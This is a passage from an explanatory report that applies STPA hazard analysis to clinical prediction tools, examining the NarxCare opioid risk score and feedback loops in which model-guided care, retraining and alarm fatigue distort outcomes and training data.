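| Select or omit features (inputs) | All except a leaked score | All except a leaked score and biased data | The same as for too little |
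| Normalise the data (put inputs on a common scale) | Wrong scores, biased data, too many false positives or negatives | The same | The same |

A list of inputs has no duration, so the team replaced the standard question about stopping too soon or continuing too long with one about quantity, which asks whether developers choose too few inputs or too many. With too few, the model might be unable to tell a patient who sees several specialists from one who sells pills. A list with too many might include method of payment, which the team feared would raise the scores of poor people. Leveson and Thomas already cover wrong amounts under "provides", so this change gives amounts their own column without adding a new type of unsafe action.

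The nine filled cells in this table and the four for the risk score make up the study's 13 unsafe control actions. The team again found no use for the timing question, although Rismani and colleagues later described a timing problem in which developers settled a design before any clinician had a say. The team also left the "not provided" column empty for all five decisions. But in its second case study, on facial recognition by police, it counted a failure to define social and ethical measures of success as an unsafe control action. That entry would also fit the opioid score, since developers could easily omit any measure of how patients in pain fare.

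Three of the five decisions probably lead to almost every hazard on the list, but a developer also needs to know which objectives or datasets to avoid. The fourth step, identifying loss scenarios, should supply that detail, but the 2022 study describes it only in general terms.

### Does the score target overdoses or diversion?

States adopted these scores to reduce overdoses and addiction. Jatho and colleagues' main finding is that the model was instead trained to minimise drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs, or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. The two aims can conflict. If doctors refuse more patients, diversion will fall because fewer prescription pills will reach the street, but deaths may rise if some of those patients buy illegal drugs. The team compares this with an algorithm for allocating extra health care whose training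 target also differed from its purpose.

In the extended version, Jatho and colleagues write that STPA exposed this mismatch in its first steps, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it. This comparison is too favorable to STPA because the mismatch was already in the literature, some of which the team relied on to build its notional system.

The finding is also probably wrong about the Overdose Risk Score. If the company's technical document is accurate, the developers trained the score on overdose deaths, not on diversion. That document appeared in September 2023, seven months after the extended study, but the study itself mentions state manuals that describe key variables as predictive of unintentional overdose death. The finding may still apply to other parts of the screen, such as the flags for many prescribers and many pharmacies, which are traditional signs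 of diversion.

A model trained on deaths can identify patients whose prescriptions resemble those of people who died, but a doctor needs to know whether this patient would be safer with the drug or without it. Two patients might have the same high score. One is taking pills faster than prescribed and might be safer with a smaller supply. The other has been stable on a high dose for years and might buy from a dealer if the doctor stopped prescribing it. The training records show what pharmacies dispensed and who died, but not what would have happened if doctors had prescribed differently.

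Sources also disagree about what the score is for. Bamboo Health now states that it "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose and that it only compares the patient's record with those of people who did. The 2019 product sheet called such scores predictive, and Appriss Health's *About NarxCare*, which Florida's health department provides to patients, says that a lower score generally goes with a lower risk of overdose. In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar conflict between marketing material, which presented the score as a way of raising awareness, and user guides, which recommended actions for particular ranges of scores. They found no document that defined which outcomes the tool was meant to improve. A team would have to settle that in the first step of STPA.

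### One correct flag in nine

Jatho and colleagues take their error rates from the economist Angela Kilby, who reported in 2016 and 2021 on models that used data and inputs similar to those of the commercial scores. Among patients with the highest 1% of scores, 11% were true positives. That group included 37% of all the patients the score was meant to find. These figures are now historical, and they are not error rates for NarxCare itself.

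Among 100,000 patients, 1,000 have scores in the top 1%, of whom 110 are true cases and 890 are not. There are about 297 true cases in total, so the other 187 are among the 99,000 patients with lower scores. The ranking is still informative, since true cases are 37 times as common in the top group as in the whole population.

Whether such a score is good enough depends on what a doctor does with it, because the same error rates can lead to very different losses. If a high score prompts the doctor to offer naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose, 890 patients get a cheap medicine they may never need. If the doctor stops prescribing opioids instead, those patients could lose their pain relief.

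In more recent tests, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the model from the company's published description, using two large datasets, one from California's monitoring program and one from insurance claims. Precision, the share of flagged patients who were true cases, ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, whereas the company reports 0.75. The figures are not directly comparable because the rebuilt models predicted treatment for addiction or diagnoses of opioid-related harm, while the company's model was trained on deaths. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data, but they do not claim that NarxCare's scores are wrong.

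A separate opioid score, built into Epic's health record system, also misses many cases. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* describes a test on 704,764 patients in 92 primary care clinics. More than 2,000 of them overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid addiction, and the software had flagged 185 of these as high-risk.

### When a refused patient looks for another doctor

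Suppose a patient has taken the same dose for back pain for five years, always from the same doctor and pharmacy. The doctor sees a high score and stops prescribing. The patient finds a second doctor, who prescribes enough for two weeks, and then a third, and fills the prescriptions wherever a pharmacist will accept them. The database now lists three prescribers and several pharmacies for this patient. A fourth doctor sees a higher score and refuses to prescribe. This would be a reinforcing loop, in which the effects of a change push it further in the same direction.

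The two studies describe parts of this loop but not the whole of it.

| Link | Stated or inferred | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A high score leads a doctor or pharmacist to refuse | Stated | Jatho and colleagues list abandonment by doctors and refusal by pharmacists. McElfresh and colleagues report that some providers use monitoring data to justify refusing treatment. |
| A refused patient looks for another prescriber | Inferred | Jatho and colleagues describe patients turning to dangerous or illegal sources, and the extra effort of getting care after a refusal. |
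| A new prescriber or pharmacy raises the score | Inferred from the inputs | The team lists choice of doctor and pharmacy as data for the algorithm, and the company's document includes both counts. |

The last link is uncertain because the database records only the drugs that pharmacies dispense. A patient whom five doctors turn away gains no new prescribers in the database. The count rises only when a new doctor prescribes a drug and a pharmacy dispenses it. Refusals also tend to reduce the total dose, another input, which would lower the score. Whether the score rises overall depends on the weights. Bamboo Health says it gives these to its clients, so a state program could calculate the net effect for patients like this one.

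If the count does raise the score, two weeks of looking for a doctor could still raise it the following year, because one of the inputs covers prescribers over two years.

The more dangerous case may be a patient who stops looking for a prescriber and buys pills from a dealer. The database would then show fewer opioid prescriptions for that patient and, in time, fewer prescribers. The risk score would fall even though the patient was in more danger, and the next doctor would see an apparent improvement.

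*FairSense* (2025) simulates a feedback loop in which doctors change prescriptions according to a patient's opioid risk score, patients with higher scores visit hospital more often, and the changed records feed into later scores. The simulation can show how a gap between two groups' average scores might grow under these assumptions, but it isn't evidence that doctors or patients behave that way.

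### Falling prescriptions and rising deaths

Jatho and colleagues argue that refusals could cause more deaths than the scores prevent. They point out that opioid prescribing and diversion fell as states adopted monitoring programs, while the overall rate of overdose deaths rose. In the 2022 study they claim only that these figures do not refute their argument, which is fair, but the figures do little to support it.

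Illicit fentanyl is an obvious alternative explanation for the rise in overdose deaths. It is far stronger than heroin and spread through the illegal drug supply during the same years. It would have killed more people even if no doctor had changed a prescription. Overdose deaths have also fallen sharply since 2023 while the monitoring programs and their scores have remained in use, so timing alone does not show that the scores caused the earlier rise.

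Fentanyl could also contribute to the harm the team describes, because it makes switching from a pharmacy to a dealer much more dangerous. National totals cannot separate these explanations. A better test would compare patients with similar records whose scores fell just above or just below a level at which doctors become cautious, and count refusals and later overdoses in each group.

HealthDay's *Email Communications Improve Clinician Engagement With Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 7,872 clinicians who were not using their monitoring program. Of those who received no email, 11.8% went on to use it. Emails about the legal duty to use the program raised that share by 26.5 percentage points, but the emails had no meaningful effect on prescribing that departed from guidelines. This suggests that access to the record alone may do little to reduce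 risky prescribing. The trial does not rule out the refusal loop, because it did not measure refusals to particular patients or the effect of showing a score.

A doctor who does not want to refuse outright may cut the dose against the patient's wishes, which is known as forced tapering. In Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, Lynn Webster argues that overestimated scores may lead to forced tapering and so could increase the risk of overdose. This is an opinion rather than a measured result, and Webster is a senior fellow at the Center for U.S. Policy, which has campaigned against NarxCare.

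Doctors have other reasons to taper. A California review that Jatho and colleagues cite links forced tapering and abandonment to doctors' fear of police investigation. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* describes how federal prescribing guidelines from 2016 led to blanket limits on doses and supply for patients new to opioids, and to concern about untreated pain. A doctor might reduce a patient's dose for any of these reasons while a high score is on the screen, in which case removing the score would not prevent the reduction.

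### What the validation studies measured

The company points to an independent study as evidence that its scores work. According to Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022), researchers recruited 1,523 people collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. They used the scores to sort participants into low, moderate and high risk, and compared these groups with participants' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on alcohol, smoking and drug use. They considered the score useful for a first screen, after which a doctor would look further.

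That is a reasonable use for a score with many false positives. But everyone in the study had already obtained a prescription and found a pharmacist willing to fill it, so the study could not measure what happens to people whom clinicians refuse.

In their 2023 review, McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all with small groups of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive and performed about as well as simpler warning flags. None of the studies tested whether using the score changed prescriptions, overdoses or deaths, and none reported how it performed for different groups of patients.

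McElfresh and colleagues contrast it with STORM, a tool that the Veterans Health Administration developed for its own patients. STORM's developers tested the model on more than 1.1 million veterans with opioid prescriptions, and later studies used randomised designs to measure its effect on patients and staff. STORM also suggests ways to reduce a patient's risk, which gives the doctor an alternative to refusing a prescription. But it predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white, and its developers had updated it only once, with data from 2014 and 2015.

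Bamboo Health says that NarxCare supports clinicians and makes no decisions. It repeats in its documents that nobody should use the information as the "sole justification" for giving or refusing a drug. Patients who think a clinician has wrongly refused them can talk to the clinician or contact the state program or medical board. The "sole justification" rule is sensible but easy to satisfy, since a doctor can nearly always give a second reason for refusing. It also produces no feedback unless someone records why clinicians refuse prescriptions.

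### Use and regulation in 2026

Published counts of the states that use NarxCare differ widely. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* counts 52 of 54 monitoring programs, and McElfresh and colleagues count 44. Bamboo Health currently claims that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare. The company also says it runs the databases of more than 40 states and territories, though not all of these use NarxCare. The higher counts probably include states that have only the database.

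The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the agency to regulate NarxCare as a device and take it off the market. *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (Axios, 2023) reports that the center argued the software had changed the practice of medicine and denied patients treatment they might need. The agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds that July, according to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. Inside Health Policy reports that the agency said it would investigate. The rejection therefore did not settle whether the score is safe or whether it is a device.

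In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision-support software (Nixon Peabody, *For 2026 FDA signals shifts in digital health framework*, 2026). The law firm sees a marked shift in approach, while *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*, by the consultancy Innolitics, describes most of the changes as clarifications.

Wang and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that NarxCare falls outside the current definition of medical device software and so avoids review before sale. They also wrote that the FDA considers software that gives a risk score for a disease or condition to be a device function. If both claims are right, the agency's guidance covers the score but its enforcement does not. For now, a state that wants to know how often a high score leads to a refusal would have to collect that data itself.

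## Loops through data: when advice changes what the model learns

A doctor's refusal to prescribe an opioid can change the inputs to the patient's next risk score. Advice can also change the outcomes that developers use as training labels, such as who dies or who develops sepsis. If the developers later retrain the model on the resulting records, it learns partly from the effects of its earlier advice.

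### Feedback and the sign of a loop

In STPA, feedback means only information, which need not make anything grow. A reinforcing loop, like the one that refused opioid prescriptions may create, amplifies a change, while a balancing loop counteracts it. Medical papers often call these positive and negative feedback loops, as Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) do in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A "positive" loop can be harmful, and the paper's example of one ends with patients dying for lack of treatment.

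A control structure shows the arrows of a loop but not their signs, so the team has to add them. A link gets a plus if more of the cause leads to more of the effect, and a minus if it leads to less. The loop is reinforcing if the product of its signs is plus, and balancing if it is minus.

| Link | Doctors withhold treatment from high-risk patients | An alarm prompts doctors to treat high-risk patients |
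|---|---|---|
| Higher predicted risk → amount of treatment | − | + |
| More treatment → number of bad outcomes | − | − |
| More bad outcomes on record → next predicted risk | + | + |
| Whole loop | + (reinforcing) | − (balancing) |

The columns differ only in the first link, the hospital's policy on high-risk patients, so the model and the treatment could be identical. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) has a clinical example of each policy. A hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted can give them extra help and so prevent the readmission. A prediction that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

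### A formula for retraining

The signs give the direction of a loop's effect but not its size. To estimate the size, suppose a model gives the same predicted risk, x, to everyone in a group of similar patients. Clinicians respond to x, and y is the share of patients who then have the bad outcome. The simplest relation between the two is a straight line:

y = r + g x

Here r is the rate without the model's influence, and g is the change in the observed rate per unit of predicted risk. The developers then retrain on the new records, and the next prediction equals y.

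The predictions stop changing when x = r + g x, which gives the fixed point x = r/(1 − g). Each retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by g, so the predictions settle if g lies between −1 and 1. At g = 1 there is no fixed point, and the prediction rises by r with each retraining. At g = −1 the prediction alternates between two values, and below −1 the swings grow until they reach 0% or 100%.

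In the table below, r is 0.10. The first model learns from records made before anyone used it, so it predicts 10%.

| Prediction | g = 0.5 | g = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 10% | 10% |
| After one retraining | 15% | 5% |
| After two | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| After three | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Fixed point | 20% | about 6.7% |

With g = 0.5, the loop doubles the patients' risk and then stops, so a reinforcing loop can do harm without growing indefinitely. At the fixed point, the model predicts a 20% risk and 20% of patients have the bad outcome. A hospital that compares predictions with outcomes would find a perfect match, but it would also find one with g = −0.5, where the loop has cut the risk by a third. The hospital therefore cannot tell from the match whether the model has helped patients or hurt them.

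### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as performative prediction, in which the use of a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings θ. In the straight-line example, the only setting is x, and D(x) is a group of patients in which a share r + g x has the bad outcome.

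*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) defines a performatively stable model as a fixed point of retraining. It cites Perdomo and colleagues (2020) for the usual condition for retraining to converge, which is that the data must not be too sensitive to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. The loss is the error that training aims to minimise, and its curvature is how sharply that error rises as the model's settings move away from their best values. If the loss in the straight-line example is the squared error, the condition is that g lies between −1 and 1.

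A stable model may not have the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces. The model that does is called performatively optimal. Neither definition includes how patients fare, and a performatively optimal model can make strange predictions. With r = 0.10 and g = −0.5, the optimal prediction is 17.5%. This exaggerated warning would prompt so much prevention that only 1.25% of patients had the bad outcome, and an outcome is easy to predict when almost nobody has it. With r = 0.6 and g = 0.4, the optimal model predicts that everyone will die, and its error is zero because everyone then does.

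Patients whose records the developers use may also react to a model's predictions differently from everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove limits on how well a model can generalise when this happens. In the worst case, predictions come true in the sample but not in the wider population, so the developers become confident in a model that fails elsewhere. They also show a trade-off between using a model to change the world and learning from the world. In some conditions, however, retraining on the distorted sample improves the generalisation guarantees.

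### Fifty deaths that improve the model's record

Suppose an intensive care unit uses a model to decide who should receive a burdensome treatment. The model classifies 100 patients as certain to die, so the unit withholds the treatment from them, and all 100 die. The treatment would have saved 50 of them. If the unit had treated everyone, the model would have been wrong about those 50. Because they died untreated, its prediction was correct for all 100.

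When the developers retrain the model, they have 100 new records of patients like these, all of whom died. The next model may give higher scores to similar patients who are slightly less ill, and the unit may then withhold treatment from them too. The loop reinforces itself, and because patients of this kind no longer get the treatment, the new records lack the evidence that could correct it.

Balcarcel and colleagues use illustrative figures to describe a similar sequence with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The unit offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not get it and dies. After five years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar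 patients. ECMO may have improved during those years, but the unit would have no records of transplant patients who benefited.

### An alarm that prevents harm and then goes silent

In the opposite case, 200 patients each have a 50% risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, so about 100 of them would have one without treatment. An alarm sounds for any patient whose predicted risk is at least 30%. Clinicians treat every patient who triggers the alarm, and the treatment prevents 60% of the events. Only 40 patients then have a dangerous fall, so the apparent risk is 20%. The developers retrain on these records, and the new model predicts a 20% risk for each of the next 200 patients.

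| Group of 200 | Predicted risk | Alarm | Events | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | Sounds | 40 | 20% |
| Second | 20% | Silent | 100 | 50% |
| Third | 50% | Sounds | 40 | 20% |
| Fourth | 20% | Silent | 100 | 50% |

The loop balances, but it is still unsafe because each silent group has 60 avoidable events. The swings do not die out, because when the prediction rises by 30 points, the observed rate falls by 30 points (g = −1).

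Retraining on all past records instead of only the latest group reduces the swings but does not stop them. The prediction then hovers around the 30% threshold, and in the long run the alarm is silent for about one group in three. On a real ward the pattern would be less regular, since clinicians would treat some patients without an alarm and might notice that the alarms had stopped.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, point out that the more effective a model and its interventions are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting the model may not be the best response. Even without retraining, a hospital could make a similar mistake if it saw that a model predicted a 50% risk when only 20% of patients had the event, concluded that the model exaggerates, and switched it off.

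Prevention can distort the records before any model is in use, because doctors already treat patients they consider at risk. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes how a doctor who recognises a high-risk patient may give extra fluids and prevent the injury, so that its model's training data link a high-risk history to a good outcome. The developers assumed that this happened too rarely to matter, but acknowledged that neither internal nor external validation could detect the bias.

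### Can accuracy reveal the harm?

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a hospital could detect such harm from a model's accuracy. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to patients near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only patients with a good outlook, meaning those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withdraws the treatment from the patients it would have helped and continues it for those it does not help.

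Survival gets worse among patients with fast-growing tumours, who already had the worse outlook. The gap between them and the other patients widens, so the model separates the two groups better and its AUC rises.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. If a treatment helps every group and goes only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the model is always self-fulfilling. Whether it is also harmful depends on whether the other patients used to get the treatment. The model's accuracy on old records makes no difference to either result.

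The table gives their conclusions for cases in which the model changes outcomes.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

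The last row describes the radiotherapy example. The first row applies to many alarms, for which a fall in AUC is a good sign because high-risk patients now do nearly as well as the others. A rule that withdraws any model whose AUC falls would therefore remove some of the most useful models.

In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models even when the treatment helped on average and worked about equally well in both groups. In some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

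They also proved a result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk have the outcome. If a model is calibrated on the old records and remains so after deployment, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. Such a model is useless for deciding on treatment, though it could still help a family to plan.

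This is consistent with the straight-line example, in which a retrained model ends up calibrated after causing a lot of harm. That model matches the new records but would fail a test on the old ones, because it predicts 20% for patients whose risk used to be 10%. A hospital that keeps its records from before deployment can run this test, although other changes in care could also explain a mismatch.

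The proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that the old policy treated everybody or nobody, and that the hospital deploys the model once without retraining it. Most hospitals treated some patients and not others before they bought a model, so they cannot look up their case in the table. They can still use the table as a warning against reading a high AUC as proof of safety.

### What the simulations found

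In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the withheld-care loop on 31,269 records from an American intensive care unit, where about 10% of patients died. They set each model's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20%, meaning that it wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. Whenever the simulated clinicians followed a wrong prediction of death, the patient's label in the new training data changed from survival to death. The researchers then updated the model and repeated the process.

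When clinicians followed every prediction, the false-positive rate rose with each update, while the AUC of a simple model stayed stable. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the loop barely changed the ranking as it pushed more survivors over the threshold. Adam and colleagues could detect the errors because their test records kept the original labels. Hospitals don't have these labels because they cannot observe which of the patients who died would otherwise have lived.

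Over two decades of records, a model that was never updated did much worse than one updated on clean data, but better than one updated on data that the loop had altered. Models that learned only from the newest records degraded fastest. An earlier study had recommended refitting on the past year's data because this adapts quickly to changes in record-keeping, but here it was among the worst choices.

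The false-positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians followed only a fixed share of predictions. Reducing their trust as the model's errors increased helped with one type of model but not another. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis because, in the simulation, every wrong prediction that a clinician follows leads to a death.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate mainly the opposite loop, in which good predictions prevent deaths. They varied from 0 to 75% the share of correct warnings that led clinicians to act and prevented the outcome. After each update, they reset the threshold so the model still caught 90% of deaths.

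In one experiment with a mortality model, only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. After a single retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and its specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 patients who survive, the lower specificity means 730 false alarms instead of 560. Performance roughly stabilised after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

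Such a large drop from so few prevented deaths is surprising. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 0.60 without any intervention, 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and 0.41 when 50% did, so preventing ten times as many deaths lowered specificity by only another 0.07. Vaid and colleagues also turned 1% of correct low-risk predictions into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a reassuring score, and this may explain part of the drop. These patients look healthy in the data, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths needs a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

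One model can also spoil the training data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warns of acute kidney injury, then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings worked, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records, and the mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Neither model had been retrained, so a hospital that checks only each model's own retraining would miss the cause.

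The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. In it, the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, and 8% to 15% when it followed the kidney model, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

These studies estimate what would happen if clinicians and treatments behaved as the researchers assumed. None observed a loop in a working hospital. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* described loops that amplify bias as "not yet observed in healthcare", and the cases Balcarcel and colleagues used seven years later were still illustrations. The lack of observed cases is only weak evidence that such loops are rare, because a hospital would struggle to identify one without recording which predictions changed treatment.

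### Testing where cases turned up before

A health agency can create a loop without treating anyone. Suppose it has 1,000 tests a week for an infection and two districts of equal size. In district A, 6% of tests are positive, and in district B, 5% are. In the first week each district gets 500 tests, which find 30 cases in A and 25 in B. The agency divides the next week's tests in proportion to the cases found, so A gets 545 and B gets 455.

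More tests find more cases, which lead to more tests, so the loop is reinforcing. After ten such adjustments, A gets about 860 of the 1,000 tests. The agency finds about 52 cases there and 7 in B, so A seems to have more than seven times as many infections, although its true rate is only a fifth higher. A model trained on these counts would learn that B is nearly free of the disease.

The example is a calculation, not a finding about a real agency. The closest research is a 2018 policing study by Ensign and colleagues, summarised by Adam and colleagues, of software that sends police to areas in proportion to the crimes discovered there. If two areas have even slightly different crime rates and the software counts only discovered crimes, it eventually sends all the police to one of them.

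Dividing the cases by the number of tests would remove most of the distortion in the example, because the agency would see 6% and 5% every week. This works only if the same kinds of people get tested in both districts. If district B has so few tests that only very ill people get one, its share of positive results will rise even if infections don't. The agency could avoid this by reserving some tests for randomly chosen people in each district.

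Never updating a public health model is also unsafe. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* describes a model that predicted flu from Google searches. It was very successful at first, but people's search habits changed, and without updates the model began to overestimate cases.

### When past spending stands in for need

Some bias that looks like the result of a feedback loop begins with the choice of training label. In a 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that identified patients with high health needs so they could get extra support. The algorithm used health costs as a stand-in for need, as Baumann (2025) explains in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. It favoured white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed.

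Costs depend on illness but also on access to care. If two patients are equally ill but one can rarely get to a doctor, that patient costs less and gets a lower score. Even perfect cost predictions would have this fault, so developers would have to predict something closer to need, such as the number of serious illnesses a patient has.

Whether the algorithm also creates a loop depends on how the extra support affects costs. If support leads to more appointments and tests, patients who get it will cost more, and a model retrained on those costs will select them again. This reinforcing loop keeps out the patients whom the first version missed. If support prevents expensive hospital stays, the patients who get it will cost less and may lose their places, which creates a balancing loop. The same programme could do both, so an analyst cannot tell from the diagram alone whether the loop is reinforcing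 or balancing, and would need to measure how costs change for supported patients. In either case, the original unfairness occurs even if the model is never retrained.

### Held-out patients, treatment records and causal targets

A direct way to learn what would happen without a model is to hide its scores from clinicians for a small, randomly chosen share of the hospital's patients. The developers then train and test the model on those patients, whose outcomes still depend on ordinary care but not on the model's advice.

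Holding out patients can cause serious harm. Suppose the hospital in the alarm example holds out 20 of the 200 patients. If nobody treats them without an alarm, 10 will have the event instead of 4. The hospital would then estimate their risk at 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 73%, which does not exclude a risk below the alarm's threshold. Holding out 200 patients over a longer period would narrow the interval to about 43% to 57% but could cause up to 60 extra events. Such a holdout is hard to justify if the hospital already knows that the alarm and the treatment work, but much easier to justify for a new model whose benefit nobody has established.

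van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some clinicians get access to the model and others do not. Comparing their patients' outcomes reveals whether the model helps, whatever happens to its AUC. They consider this better than a comparison of outcomes before and after deployment, because other changes in care could explain the difference. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials are the gold standard but object that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

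Another remedy is to record which predictions clinicians saw and what they did in response. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to start now, because records made without this information stay in the archive permanently. They tested two ways of using such data. One was to add an input showing which patients had received care because of a prediction, but models tended to rely too heavily on it. The other was to drop those patients from the training data, which leaves fewer examples of the patients the model is meant to identify. Both methods only partly restored performance.

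Adam and colleagues had better results with a cruder version. They dropped every new patient for whom the model had predicted death, and this worked almost as well as removing only the wrong labels, which no real hospital could identify. The kind of loop probably explains the difference. In the withheld-care simulation, the records to remove were false deaths, and the original training data still contained plenty of true ones. In the alarm example, dropping the treated patients would remove all 200 and leave the developers with no recent data on high-risk patients.

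In the third approach, the model estimates two risks for each patient instead of one, the risk with treatment and the risk without it. For the patients whom the intensive care unit judged hopeless, the risk of death would be 50% with treatment and 100% without, which would give the unit a strong reason to treat them. For the patients with the alarm, the risk of the event would be 20% with treatment and 50% without. Treating more of these patients changes how many of them have the event but does not change either estimate, so a correctly retrained model would not stop raising the alarm.

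Such a model needs data on similar patients with and without the treatment, ideally from a randomised trial. Ordinary records can make a treatment look harmful because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. Developers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impressions. In the withheld-care unit, comparing treated with untreated patients would also mean comparing different years, because the old records contain only treated patients and the new ones only untreated patients.

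Each remedy therefore depends partly on the others. Treatment records are of little use for estimating a treatment's effect if every high-risk patient gets the same care, and randomly varying care helps little unless someone records who was treated. Keeping records costs the least and puts no patient at risk, so a hospital could reasonably require it before anyone retrains a model on its data.

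## Loops through staff and institutions, and feedback that never arrives

A feedback loop can form even if nobody retrains the model, because people respond to it. Nurses learn which alarms they can ignore, doctors get less practice at work the software does for them, and managers react to the results.

### Following a control action until it returns

Analysts can search for these loops in the control structure they drew in the second step of STPA. They list every control action, including those of managers and committees, and ask whose behaviour each one changes in practice, whether or not anyone intended the change. They then ask what the new behaviour affects, such as workload, records or the number of complaints, and who responds to that effect. They repeat these questions until they return to the original control action or reach a result that nobody sees.

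Suppose a patient on the hypothetical ward dies of untreated sepsis, and the hospital committee adds a second alarm. The trail might be:

1. The committee adds an alarm.
2. Nurses get more alarms per shift, most of them false, and begin to dismiss some without checking the patient.
3. A nurse dismisses a correct alarm, and another patient goes untreated.
4. The committee reviews the case and adds a third alarm.

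The usual table of unsafe control actions could list every one of these events without revealing the loop, because each row covers one controller at one moment, so someone has to connect the rows. Nearly everything in a hospital eventually affects everything else, so it helps to keep only the links where the team can name who changes their behaviour and why.

### What signs and delays add

*Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) presents a typical control structure for a hospital's record system. As usual, its arrows have no plus or minus signs, and delays appear only later, as possible causes in the loss scenarios.

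Each item in a causal loop diagram is a quantity that can rise or fall, so "alarm software" becomes "false alarms per shift". Each arrow has a plus or minus sign, as in the loops through data, and two short lines across an arrow mark a long delay. The delays below are guesses for the hypothetical ward.

| Link | Sign | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| More alarm rules → more false alarms per shift | + | None |
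| More false alarms → share of alarms that nurses check | − | Weeks |
| Larger share checked → number of untreated patients | − | Hours |
| More untreated patients → more alarm rules | + | Months |

The two minuses cancel out, so the loop is reinforcing. The delays explain why a sensible committee might not notice it. Suppose the ward has 50 alarms a week, of which 5 are correct, and nurses check 80% of them, so they reach an average of 4 patients with sepsis a week. The new alarm adds 40 alarms a week, including one for a sixth patient whom the old alarm missed. For the first few weeks nurses still check 80%, so they reach an average of 4.8 patients. The committee reviews the figures after a month and sees an improvement.

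Three months later, the nurses are tired of the alarms and check only 60% of them. They now reach an average of 3.6 patients a week, fewer than before the committee added the new alarm. The new alarm helps only if nurses check more than two thirds of all alarms.

The same diagram can include a balancing loop, in which more false alarms lead to more complaints, which lead the hospital to remove rules. Whether the number of alarms stabilizes depends on which loop is stronger. A committee will probably respond faster to a death than to complaints about false alarms.

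### Four thousand rules at Veterans Affairs

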